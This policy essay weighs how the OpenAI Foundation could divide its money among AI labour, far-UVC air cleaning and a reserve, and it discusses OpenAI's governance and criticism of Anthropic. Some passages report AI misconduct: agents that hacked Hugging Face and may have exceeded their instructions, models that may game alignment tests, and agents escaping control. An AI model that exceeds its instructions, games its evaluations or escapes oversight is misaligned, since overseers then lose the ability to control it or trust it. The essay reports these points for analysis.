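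| Strong AI in a few fields only | Useful work in those fields; training material for the others | Human teams in the fields where AI is weak |

Delays and mistakes are easiest to recover from if AI progress is gradual. Hospitals have time to install repairs, and a foundation that backs a poor project can learn from it and try again. The main hard deadlines come from dangers that don't depend on AI, such as a natural pandemic.

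If progress is fast and the best models are on sale, attackers can probably buy them too, so agents should start with the flaws that would do the most damage. The foundation could buy a great deal of labour but might lack the things that labour needs. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra advised specialising now in whatever will be hardest for AI to do at that point. That includes stockpiles and the kind of health data that Mahajan and Trefethen announced grants for, since tumour samples could take two years to collect.

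If the leading company keeps its best model to itself, the foundation can buy only weaker ones. Outside attackers would lack the best model too, unless they stole it, so the company's own power might become the greater worry. The foundation might not know it was in this scenario. To make such secrecy harder, Cotra would like companies to publish their highest internal test scores regularly, perhaps every three months, whether or not they have a product to release.

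There are also arrangements between open sale and secrecy. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* (May 2026) that vetted developers and US government partners could use its biology model, GPT-Rosalind, for biodefence. In October the British government set up a laboratory to use AI against biological threats, with up to £300 million in backing, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are providing up to £200 million of that in credits and model access. A foundation could ask for something similar, but it should insist on access to the best model the company uses internally, because credits for an older one would be much less useful in an emergency.

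AI could become strong in only a few fields whether progress is fast or gradual. In Cotra's worst version of this scenario, AI is superb at making the next models learn more efficiently but useless for everything else, even safety research that closely resembles AI research. A billion dollars of inference would then buy almost nothing useful. Wiblin suggested that a specialised model for designing viruses might arrive before any model with enough knowledge of medicine and society to suggest countermeasures, in which case only defences already in place would help. A foundation that moves all its money from salaries to inference because AI is good at mathematics and code would be badly prepared for either case.

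### Three economic paths to 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the difference between gradual and fast progress. Its model of the American economy separates cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) from all others. In the model, AI does or assists with a growing share of cognitive work, and people who lose their jobs have to look for new ones, often in unfamiliar occupations. The model's three scenarios all start from mid-2026, when AI was involved in roughly 1.4% of the economy's work.

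| In 2030 | No AI | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of national income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
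| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

The wage figures suggest an order for a foundation's spending. On the extreme path, electricians and builders earn a third more than they would have without AI, so installing equipment in thousands of schools would cost more in 2030 than now. The engineers who check agents' work belong to the cognitive group, in which almost one worker in five is unemployed. The foundation might find checkers easily and electricians only with difficulty, which is a reason to do the physical work first. (The model gives everyone in a group the same wage, so it can't show whether people who are good at checking AI would become scarce.)

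Benefit offices would also have about three times as many unemployed people to serve, so helping with their casework should become a higher priority for the AI workforce. Philanthropy couldn't replace the lost income, because keeping cognitive workers' income where it would have been without AI would take about 9% of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare.

Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the three paths and think current data can't rule any of them out. Nearly all the difference between the paths appears after 2027, so a funder can't wait for GDP figures before deciding what to build.

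Even the extreme path is milder than the future Cotra worries about. The model leaves out catastrophic risks and rapid advances in robotics, and it assumes AI speeds up research only slightly because physical tasks still hold research back. Korinek and colleagues say this effect on research is probably a lower bound. The model also doesn't cover whether outsiders can buy the best AI, which matters a great deal to a foundation saving money to buy it.

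### A worked portfolio

This illustrative example uses invented probabilities and values to show how much access matters. A foundation divides its budget between AI labour now (A), physical defences (B) and a reserve for later AI labour (C). The table shows how useful each is in each scenario. The example leaves out the scenario with strong AI in a few fields because it can occur alongside any of the others and mainly affects what A and C would buy.

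| | Gradual | Fast, on sale | Fast, withheld | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| A: AI labour now | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3.0 |
| B: Physical defences | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| C: Reserve for later AI labour | 2 | 8 | 0 | 3.4 |

The expected value is the average of the three values, weighted by probability. For the reserve it is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.4.

If the foundation put everything into the use with the highest expected value, it would soon run out of good projects. So suppose that the benefit from each use grows with the square root of the money it gets:

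benefit = v × √x

Four times as much money does twice as much good. The foundation gets the most from its budget when an extra dollar would do the same amount of good in all three uses. The benefit of an extra dollar is proportional to v/√x, where v is the expected value of a use and x is its share of the budget. For that benefit to be equal across uses, √x has to be proportional to v, so each share has to be proportional to v².

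The squares are 9, 12.25 and 11.56, which gives about 27% for AI labour now, 37% for physical defences and 35% for the reserve.

Now suppose that fast progress is just as likely as before, but companies will probably withhold their best models. The probabilities become 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The expected values of A and B stay the same, while C's falls from 3.4 to 1.8. The shares become about 37%, 50% and 13%, so the reserve loses more than 60% of its money even though the forecast of AI progress hasn't changed.

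The foundation could also try to raise the reserve's value. If it signed an agreement that made the reserve worth 4 when companies withhold their models, half its value when they sell them, the reserve's expected value would return to 3.4 and its share to 35%, and the whole portfolio would do about 16% more good. The foundation could spend a quarter of its budget on such an agreement and be no worse off. Buying shares to hedge against compute prices wouldn't help here.

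These results depend partly on the square root. If every doubling of the money added the same benefit, the shares would be proportional to v, and the reserve would fall from 34% to 22%. Valuing an unused reserve at zero is also harsh, since the foundation could spend it on something else. If that spending were worth 1, the reserve's share in the pessimistic case would be 19% instead of 13%, still much smaller than when the foundation expected to be able to buy.

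Physical defences get the largest share in both cases because they are useful in every scenario. That assumes they work, which is the main uncertainty in the best-known plan for them.

### Pannu's plan to end airborne transmission

Jassi Pannu, who studies pandemic preparedness at Johns Hopkins University, won Dwarkesh Patel's essay contest with a plan for the OpenAI Foundation to stop diseases from spreading through indoor air. Funding this plan is the strongest alternative to spending on AI labour because it specifies what to buy, would still be useful if AI progress stalled, and doesn't depend on any company's willingness to sell a model.

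Pannu observes that most spending meant to make AI go well is insurance against catastrophe. She prefers projects with a "dual payoff", which make ordinary life much better and also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. For example, air-cleaning equipment could prevent flu and other everyday infections, which researchers increasingly link to dementia and heart disease. She estimates that this would add more than $1 trillion a year to world GDP. The equipment would also already be in place if someone released an engineered virus.

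She argues that AI-run experiments will bring cures sooner, but that the ability to manipulate simple pathogens will probably arrive before the ability to design treatments for complicated bodies. Defences should therefore be installed in buildings before it gets easier to start an outbreak.

Pannu wants modern buildings to clean the air, just as they already supply clean water, carry away sewage and keep food cold. Her main tool is far-UVC, ultraviolet light that inactivates germs at wavelengths she considers safe for people. Researchers have long suspected that it would work at scale, and she blames the delay in adopting it mainly on markets and politics. She cites smallpox as a precedent. Edward Jenner showed in 1796 that vaccination could prevent the disease, but the campaign that wiped it out began only in 1967 and took about ten years, with little new technology.

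| Step | Years | Cost | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and trials | 1–3 | $5 billion | Safety studies, a specification for the lamps, and trials showing a cut in transmission of more than 30% |
| Purchase guarantees | 1–5 | $15 billion | Orders for 100,000 lamps, then 1 million, then 10 million, with stricter requirements for the later orders |
| Installation | 2–7 | $15–25 billion | Lamps in hospitals and care homes in 50 large metropolitan areas, then in schools, airports and crowded workplaces |
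| Politics and handover | 1–10 | $3–5 billion | A public campaign, and thousands of trained people who would go into government |

Pannu puts the total at about $40–60 billion over ten years, although the four steps add up to $38–50 billion. Her total is 24–36% of what the OpenAI Foundation held at the end of 2025. She would spend the rest on other projects with a dual payoff.

She expects the guarantees to attract $30–50 billion of private money by the fifth year. By the tenth, every primary school and major transport hub in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, would have germ-reducing equipment. Seasonal flu deaths would be 60% lower, and a respiratory pathogen would be a tenth as likely to cause a pandemic. Governments would take over most of the buying once pilot projects in three OECD countries had cut transmission by at least 40%.

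Pannu sits on the board of Blueprint Biosecurity and would hire its director, Jacob Swett, to run the research. Swett may well be the best person for the job, but the Foundation should ask someone else to judge the trials.

### Whether the lamps would work, and what they would cost

The closest evidence is discouraging, though it comes from a different device. In *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues tested conventional ultraviolet air cleaners in four Australian care homes between 2021 and 2023. They divided each home into two zones, ran the devices in one zone for six weeks, and then swapped. Zones had 3.81 infections per six-week period with the devices on and 4.17 with them off, a difference of about 9% that could easily be chance. A later, unplanned analysis of the whole study found 12.2% fewer infections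 a week with the devices on.

The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from 23% fewer infections to 9% more, so even the largest reduction in that range is smaller than Pannu's 30%. But these devices disinfect air as it circulates past them, while far-UVC lamps can shine into the space where people are breathing. The researchers also put none of the devices in bedrooms, where residents may have caught many of their infections.

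A British trial of portable air filters found no benefit either. CIDRAP News' *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* reports that 48 homes received filters and 47 did not. The trial counted a home as using its filters properly if they ran at least 20% of the time. Staff mostly chose the quietest setting, and one resident would turn off the nearest filter to save electricity. Two outside scientists calculated that the filters cleaned the air once or twice an hour, compared with the American standard of five times. The trial is fair evidence of what happens when busy homes receive portable filters, but it doesn't properly test whether clean air prevents infection. It supports Pannu's preference for equipment that is built in and needs no attention.

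The most encouraging figure is a 90% fall in tuberculosis transmission in South African hospital wards. The chief executive and chief scientist of Aerolamp, which makes and sells germicidal lamps, discuss this preliminary result in Complex Systems' *The economics of putting germicidal light in every room*. A school would probably see a smaller effect, because schoolchildren also infect each other on buses and at home, whereas patients spend most of the day on the ward. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, by Nix, Meeker and colleagues, describes the design of a randomised trial of far-UVC in long-term care, which is a much better test of Pannu's assumption.

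Pannu also writes that ending airborne transmission would take catastrophic pandemics "entirely off the table". Her own target is a more modest tenfold reduction in risk, but even that may be hard to reach. *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks* estimates that mass use of ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light would cut the transmission of a measles-like pathogen by 68%, about a third of the effort needed to prevent such a pandemic. If each patient would otherwise have infected 15 people, they would still infect about five. If the same cut applied to a disease that normally spreads to three people, each patient would infect slightly fewer than one, and the outbreak would die out. These measures might therefore stop many pandemics but only slow the most contagious ones, which would still give people more time to make vaccines.

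The price of the lamps is uncertain too. If the $15 billion guarantee had to pay for all 11.1 million lamps in full, it would cover about $1,350 per lamp. Damon Binder has argued that filters clean air more cheaply than far-UVC, based on a lamp that costs $2,500. In reply, jefftk (2026), in *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration*, points to a lamp that costs about $500. The guarantee would buy 6 million lamps at the higher price and 30 million at the lower. In the same reply, jefftk adds that far-UVC performs much better in large rooms and that filters are noisy. Experience in the British care homes suggests that noise is a serious problem.

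Governments would have to pay for most of the installation. *Are Far-UVC Interventions Overhyped?*, a review by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, cites an estimate of $120–420 billion for improving the air in American buildings. A commenter pointed out that the original figure covers only public buildings. Pannu's whole budget would pay for at most half of the low end of that range, and that is for one country. If politicians lose interest, the Foundation will still have protected hospitals and schools in 50 metropolitan areas, which is useful but far from enough to end airborne transmission.

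The plan could still be a bargain. In *Cost-benefit analysis of far-UVC lamps for reducing indoor infection transmission*, Matysik, Christian and colleagues (2026) modelled the lamps' use in Switzerland and Germany and found them highly cost-effective in both ordinary winters and pandemics, though they say the lamps still need testing in real buildings. If the plan achieved 1% of the $1 trillion a year that Pannu hopes for, its benefits would match $60 billion of the Foundation's money in six years.

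The Foundation could pay for the $5 billion of research now without committing to the rest. Pannu's timetable would put lamps in hospitals from the second year, before the trials finish at the end of the third. It would be better to make the early hospitals part of the trials, so that a disappointing result could stop the larger orders. AI labour could help by modelling how air moves through a building and analysing the trial results.

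Pannu's principle also supports some kinds of AI labour. Repairs to hospital software protect patients in an ordinary year and would matter much more during a wave of AI-run attacks. The principle counts most heavily against the reserve, which does no good until someone spends it.

### Guarantees, insurance, prizes and new organisations

Other proposals would use the Foundation's money to get other people to act. Pathways AI looks for cases held back by a lack of capital, because a funder that gave out ordinary grants ten or a hundred times as fast would soon run out of good organisations to support.

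In a purchase guarantee, or advance market commitment, the buyer signs a binding contract to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if it meets set conditions on quality and price. Donors used one worth $1.5 billion to get pneumococcal vaccines made for poorer countries. Pathways AI suggests guarantees for whole categories of AI-driven advances, for example in the biosciences, so that investors would start companies sooner.

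A guarantee has an unusual advantage if companies withhold their best models, because a company that refuses to sell access might still use its model to design a product that has a guaranteed buyer. The foundation would benefit from the model without having access to it, but it would also enrich a company that might already have too much power. If nobody delivers, the foundation pays nothing, but it has to keep the money available, so it can't promise the same billion dollars to vaccine makers and to AI agents in crunch time.

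Prizes also pay for results and leave the method to the entrants. In 2009, Netflix paid $1 million to a team that improved its film recommendations by a set amount, measured on ratings the entrants couldn't see. A foundation could do the same for a sensor that detects a particular virus in the air at a fixed concentration and cost. A prize for the best use of AI in hospitals would be much harder to judge, so it would probably go to whoever gave the best presentation. Entrants may well use AI agents, so the rules need the same protection against cheating as the tests a foundation sets for agents it employs directly.

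Pathways AI's reinsurance proposal deals with losses that prevention fails to stop. Many insurers don't yet offer policies for AI risks, and Pathways AI doubts that hospitals, utilities and local governments will buy such policies once they are available. The Foundation could make insurers more willing to sell them by covering the insurers' most extreme losses from rogue agents or AI-enabled attacks.

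One attack could hit many insured customers at once. Suppose 5,000 hospitals each have $10 million of cover. If 1% of them made a full claim in an ordinary year, the bill would be $500 million. If a flaw in shared software let attackers into 20% of them, and each made a full claim, it would be $10 billion. A disaster involving AI might also cause OpenAI's share price to fall, so the Foundation could face its biggest bill when its shares had lost value. It would need to back the insurance with assets other than OpenAI shares.

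Pathways AI also proposes that the Foundation start organisations itself. The Foundation would work like a venture studio, an investor that develops an idea, finds founders for it and helps them build the company. One such studio, Sutter Hill, invested $3.1 billion in 2021, so spending billions a year this way is possible. Most of the new organisations would stay small, and the plan relies on a few growing large enough to use $1 billion over their lifetimes. However, good founders and managers are scarce, and more money won't quickly increase their number.

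This spending should therefore also come before crunch time, and it could make the reserve more valuable. A foundation that suddenly wanted to buy $5 billion of AI labour would struggle to spend the money well, even on the best model available, if none of its grantees already knew which biological defences were missing and could direct the agents.

### When to change the split

A foundation should write down in advance what evidence would make it move money, because people easily explain away bad news about a plan they have chosen. Korinek and colleagues think that data on four things will gradually show which path the economy is on: the share of tasks AI can do, how many firms use it, how much it raises productivity on each task, and how long displaced workers take to find jobs. These data are useful but may arrive too late if progress is fast.

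In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra suggested some earlier signals. One is the share of an AI company's code changes that AI both writes and reviews, which shows how good the models are and how far people have stopped checking their work. Companies could also give a new model to some teams before others and compare how much they get done. Cotra doubts that benchmark scores alone would convince anyone, because models eventually reach the top of every benchmark and researchers then build a harder one. Faster discoveries inside the companies would be clear evidence, but they would come late.

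Forecasts can fill some of the gap. Cotra's grantmaking helped the Forecasting Research Institute set up a panel of 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and highly accurate forecasters, who predict specific developments over six months to five years. A foundation could record which members were right and give their next forecasts more weight.

The table gives examples of rules, with invented thresholds.

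| Evidence | Change to the split |
|---|---|
| AI use and productivity follow the modest path through 2028 | Move part of the reserve into AI labour now |
| Two leading companies keep their best models from outside buyers for three months | Cut the reserve; speed up physical defences and negotiations over access |
| A company signs a binding agreement to supply its best model | Rebuild the reserve |
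| Trials show that far-UVC cuts transmission by more than 30% | Begin the large orders for lamps |
| Good trials find a cut of less than 10% | Stop buying lamps; consider ventilation, filters and stocks of masks |

Suppose evidence of the first kind raised the probability of gradual progress in the worked portfolio from 0.5 to 0.8, and lowered the probabilities of the other two scenarios to 0.12 and 0.08. The shares would become about 44% for AI labour now, 34% for physical defences and 22% for the reserve. The share for physical defences would hardly change, so the foundation could keep building them while it waited for better evidence about AI.

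Slow projects need to start on weaker evidence than quick ones. A foundation can buy more inference within days, but it can't get a mask factory or a trained team of checkers that fast.

Agents are the easiest thing to buy in a panic, which makes false alarms dangerous. Suppose there is a 10% chance that crunch time begins in a given year, and an alarm goes off in 80% of the years when it does and 10% of the years when it doesn't. Over 100 years, there would be eight true alarms and nine false ones, so after one alarm, the chance that crunch time has begun is only 47%. If a second, independent alarm with the same record went off, the chance would be 88%.

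Independent alarms are hard to find. A company's account of its own progress and a benchmark score for its latest model may both be misleading for the same reason. An outside trial that measures how fast people finish real work would be a better second source, but each month spent waiting for its results uses up about 8% of a one-year crunch time.

A foundation could therefore release part of its reserve after the first alarm and spend it on work that would be useful even if the alarm were false. If it spent $2 billion of a $10 billion reserve on securing hospitals and water systems, they would still have safer software after a false alarm, though the foundation might have bought it too early and paid too much. Spending all $10 billion on preparing for a model that never arrived would make its board much less likely to believe the next alarm. Limiting how much it can spend after any single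 alarm would at least leave some money in case the next one were real.

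## The objection that this is not the core mission of AI organisations

Even a foundation that divides its budget sensibly can face the complaint that hospital software and clean air are outside its mission. Some lawyers and former OpenAI employees think OpenAI's nonprofit exists to control how the company builds AI, and that no amount of grantmaking could make up for losing that control. Some safety researchers want organisations with rare knowledge of AI to use it to make AI safe, since plenty of others can fund medical research. And some critics suspect that good works shield AI companies from criticism for racing to build dangerous systems. These complaints need separate answers, because a foundation could satisfy the lawyers and still waste its experts' time, or use its experts well and still shield the companies from criticism.

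### What OpenAI's charitable purpose requires

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose legal purpose is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Building AGI is only one way to pursue that purpose. In its charter, OpenAI promises to consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve the same outcome.

In late 2024 OpenAI planned to move control of its business to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors balance profit against a stated public benefit. The nonprofit would have kept shares and hired staff to run charitable projects in health care, education and science. In April 2025 legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, *Not for Private Gain* (2025), asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan.

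They argued that no sum of money would serve the nonprofit's purpose better than control of one of the world's leading AI companies. The nonprofit's directors owe a duty to the public, which the attorneys general can enforce. In the planned company, only shareholders could have sued over the balance between profit and public benefit, and they would have had a strong financial reason to favour profit.

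OpenAI changed the plan after both attorneys general intervened, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The table compares the six safeguards the letter's signatories wanted to protect with the terms OpenAI agreed to in October 2025. Those terms come from a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

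| Safeguard in the letter | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission; elsewhere they can weigh profit |
| Directors owe the public a duty that attorneys general can enforce | The Foundation's directors still do |
| A cap on investors' profits, with the rest going to the nonprofit | No cap |
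| A majority of independent directors | Required for the company's board |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | No such promise |
| OpenAI stops competing with, and helps, a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI | The company has to publish the charter, which contains this promise, as its principles |

The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the company's risk thresholds would allow the release. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control. Its board can also decide to give up the special shares that carry the Foundation's power.

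The letter's signatories therefore got most of what they wanted on control and much less on money. But Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. The board did try something like this in November 2023, when it fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that staff revolted, investors applied pressure and Altman was back four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him left. The right to dismiss a chief executive gives a board little control if the staff would leave too.

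Critics also point out that OpenAI dropped "safely" from its mission in its tax filing for 2024. The mission had been to build AI that "safely benefits humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who first noticed the change, wrote that it would now be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety. OpenAI says its goal has not changed.

The removal of "safely" matters less than it sounds. In Gioino's list of past filings, the word appears only in those for 2022 and 2023, although earlier ones also mentioned safe AI. The new wording matches the legal purpose that the letter's signatories wanted to enforce. The company's certificate of incorporation requires it to put the mission first on safety issues, and that requirement has more force than a sentence on a tax form. It may be more revealing that the filing that removed "safely" also dropped a statement found in every earlier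 version, that OpenAI was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

The Foundation answers the legal complaint by saying that its purpose specifies a benefit but not how to achieve it. Taylor describes building powerful AI as only part of the mission, alongside using AI to solve hard problems and helping society prepare for new dangers. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) compare AI resilience to seat belts, driving licences and crash tests, which made cars useful to more people without stopping anyone from driving.

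That is a reasonable reading of the purpose, since a hospital that closes for a week after an AI-run attack has not benefited from AGI. But almost any good cause would fit the purpose, so the Foundation can repair hospital software under it but can't use it to decide whether to do that first. Grants also can't fulfil the duty to control the company. Spending a billion dollars on software repairs would not excuse the approval of a model that the safety committee should have stopped.

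### Whether AI experts should stick to AI safety

Many foundations can pay for cancer research, but very few organisations can examine a leading AI model from the inside, employ people who know how to test one, or stop its release. It seems wasteful for those few to do work that others could do, particularly when so much safety work remains unfinished.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report that rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend) in its models as low. Its previous rating was "very low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. METR, the outside testing organisation that Cotra joined, then reviewed this part of the report.

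Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have guessed.

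The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also have blocked publication, though it removed nothing. The reasoning is still worrying, because safety that depends on a model's limited abilities disappears as the model improves.

The models are improving fast. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing AI twice as quickly as last year, even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a slower pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Outsiders can't easily check this. According to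 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

The methods are immature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" at best. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment scores, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, adds that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much.

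The researchers who want AI experts to concentrate on AI have a strong case, but it is more about people's time than about money. Suppose the OpenAI Foundation gave away $8 billion a year and employed 20 people who understood AI safety well. Safety charities spend about $1 billion a year in total. Even if the Foundation doubled that by giving another $1 billion, it would have $7 billion left for other work. But if its 20 experts spent one day a week reading applications from city governments, safety work would lose the equivalent of four full-time people, whom the Foundation could not quickly replace. It should hire people who know about cities to read those applications.

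This answer gets weaker as AI gets better at safety research. If agents could do most of that research, and people or software could check it fast enough, safety work might use the whole $8 billion. Any money spent on city services would then reduce the amount available for alignment.

The answer is also weaker for AI companies than for foundations, because a company can use the same chips to repair hospital software, study alignment or train its next model. Taking chips for public work from the next training run slows the company somewhat, but taking them from its safety researchers diverts resources from safety, as the critics fear. When a company pledges AI labour, outsiders should therefore ask which of its teams will have fewer chips.

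Some resilience work makes AI itself less dangerous, so organisations doing it largely don't have to choose between safety and public service. Benton mentions the hundreds of OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face this summer. Better-defended computers limit what such agents can do, whether a criminal sent them or they exceeded their instructions. Better defences also make it harder to steal a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it.

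### Sorting the work by its closeness to the mission

The table sorts four kinds of public work, starting with the closest to the mission of making AI go well.

| Work | How it serves the mission | What an AI organisation can add |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | Limits harm from criminals who use AI and from agents that escape control | The strongest models, and knowledge of how agents misbehave |
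| Biological defence | Limits harm from pathogens that AI helps someone design | Knowledge of what models could teach an attacker |
| Disease research | Delivers a large benefit from AI but hardly reduces its dangers | Models and computing time |
| City services | Brings AI's benefits to people who might miss them | Mostly cheap access |

Work within each row varies widely in how close it is to the mission. Protecting the computers that hold a leading model's weights is closer than repairing a hospital's scheduling tool, although both are cyber defence. In biology, deciding which questions a model should refuse requires more AI expertise than installing ultraviolet lamps in schools, which is a job for electricians. Improving public services with AI might also reduce AI's dangers, if officials who used good AI every day became better at regulating it, but this would be slow and uncertain.

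The order also depends on the organisation's mission. A charity that exists to prevent AI catastrophes should probably not take on the work in the bottom two rows. The OpenAI Foundation's purpose is broader, and a cure for Alzheimer's disease found with AI's help would be one of the clearest ways for AGI to benefit people. But benefiting "all of humanity" is a high standard, and the Foundation's first large round of grants went to American nonprofits.

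Taylor's March plan for AI resilience covered children's safety, biosecurity and the safety of AI models, but did not list cyber defence, which is perhaps the best match between what the public needs and what OpenAI can do. Zaremba has since included it. If a health charity or a development bank would run a project lower in the table just as well, the Foundation could fund that organisation without involving its own experts.

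### Whether good works excuse a dangerous race

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but "races to build it first", and that it uses "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. They call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

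The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. The statement makes three charges against Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026) in *'Not a safe AI company'*. The first is that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as one of its main advantages. The second is that in February it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for dangerous models, by dropping its promises to pause even if rivals did not. The third is that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

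*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed within a week. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and three mathematicians who have won the Fields Medal. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI's dangers, signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Verdon presumably does not want Anthropic to slow down, so the signatures show wide distrust of Anthropic more than agreement about what it should do instead.

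The statement is about safety branding and does not mention charitable giving, but the same suspicion could easily extend to gifts, and Anthropic had announced a very large one a month earlier. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) promised 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholders' approval, to a new Public Benefit Fund. The company might use the fund for big donations to charities or for payments to particular groups, such as workers who lose income because of AI. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of the share sale, 5% is worth $75 billion. Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) puts the total, including the founders' pledges and a scheme that matches employees' gifts, at roughly 20% of the shares, or about $300 billion at that price.

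The fund's design gives people at Anthropic a charitable reason to want faster growth. For every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline, the board may add another 2% of the shares to the fund. If the value rose 50% above the baseline, the fund could go from 5% of the old value to 7% of the new one, or 2.1 times as much money. An engineer worried about unemployment could conclude that releasing the next model sooner would do the most good.

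One exchange comes close to showing a gift used as a substitute for safety. Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies, had listed signs that Anthropic was racing, including $500 billion of deals for computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research and the abandoned promises to pause. Amodei answered with a list of things Anthropic had done for safety at a cost to its business. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the list in nine items, including support for a Californian AI safety law, strict filters on biological questions, the delay to Mythos and the gift of shares.

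The law, the filters and the delay restricted how Anthropic could build or sell its models. The gift did not make any model safer, so it does not belong in an answer to Calvin. It was only one of nine items, and Amodei's defence would be just as good without it. Amodei mainly argues that a leading company can show the whole industry how to build AI responsibly. If true, that would justify some of the racing, but Calvin's list includes some reasons to doubt it.

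The dates also count against the idea that the fund served as an excuse for racing. Anthropic announced the fund eight months after it dropped its promises to pause, and competition was already pushing every leading company to go faster. To show substitution, a critic would need evidence that gifts let a company take risks that its staff, customers or regulators would otherwise have resisted.

To test this cheaply, researchers could give 2,000 voters the same account of a company's safety record and add a paragraph about its donations for a randomly chosen half. If those readers wanted weaker rules for the company than the other half did, the donations would be making them more lenient. The researchers could repeat this with engineers considering a job there, or with legislative staff.

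Company records could also show whether the share of computing time for safety research fell in the years when donations rose, or whether lobbyists mentioned the donations while opposing a safety bill. Either would be a bad sign. Someone could also compare charities that accepted a company's money with similar ones that did not, to see whether the recipients stopped criticising it. There is already some evidence on the other side. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training this year to improve safety, after a series of incidents. At present there is good evidence that companies are racing, but only weak evidence that giving helps them do it.

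A charity that needs the help should not have to wait for a better experiment. It can accept a company's AI labour on the condition that the company does not use the charity's name in marketing and that the charity stays free to criticise the company publicly. A funder that arranges the work could publish how much AI labour each company gives away next to how much it spends on safety, so that people don't mistake one for the other.

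### Who chooses the largest problems

Taylor writes that the OpenAI Foundation wants AI to help with "humanity's hardest problems". The Foundation's eleven-person board decides which problems those are.

The Delaware Department of Justice states that the Foundation's legal beneficiaries are all of humanity and that Delaware's attorney general represents them. Voters in Delaware elect that official, and voters in California elect the other attorney general who supervises the Foundation, but a farmer in Bangladesh has no say in whether the money goes to dengue forecasts or Alzheimer's research.

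Altman and Pachocki write that a key long-term role for people will be "deciding what is worth doing", and that companies alone should not shape the future. That is hard to reconcile with a small board choosing which problems a charity that holds $167 billion works on.

Private choice does have advantages. Voters rarely reward politicians for preventing a pandemic, so governments neglect some defences that a foundation can pay for. Foundations can also support unpopular research, and if one chooses badly, others may choose better, though this protection is weaker when one funder is much larger than the rest.

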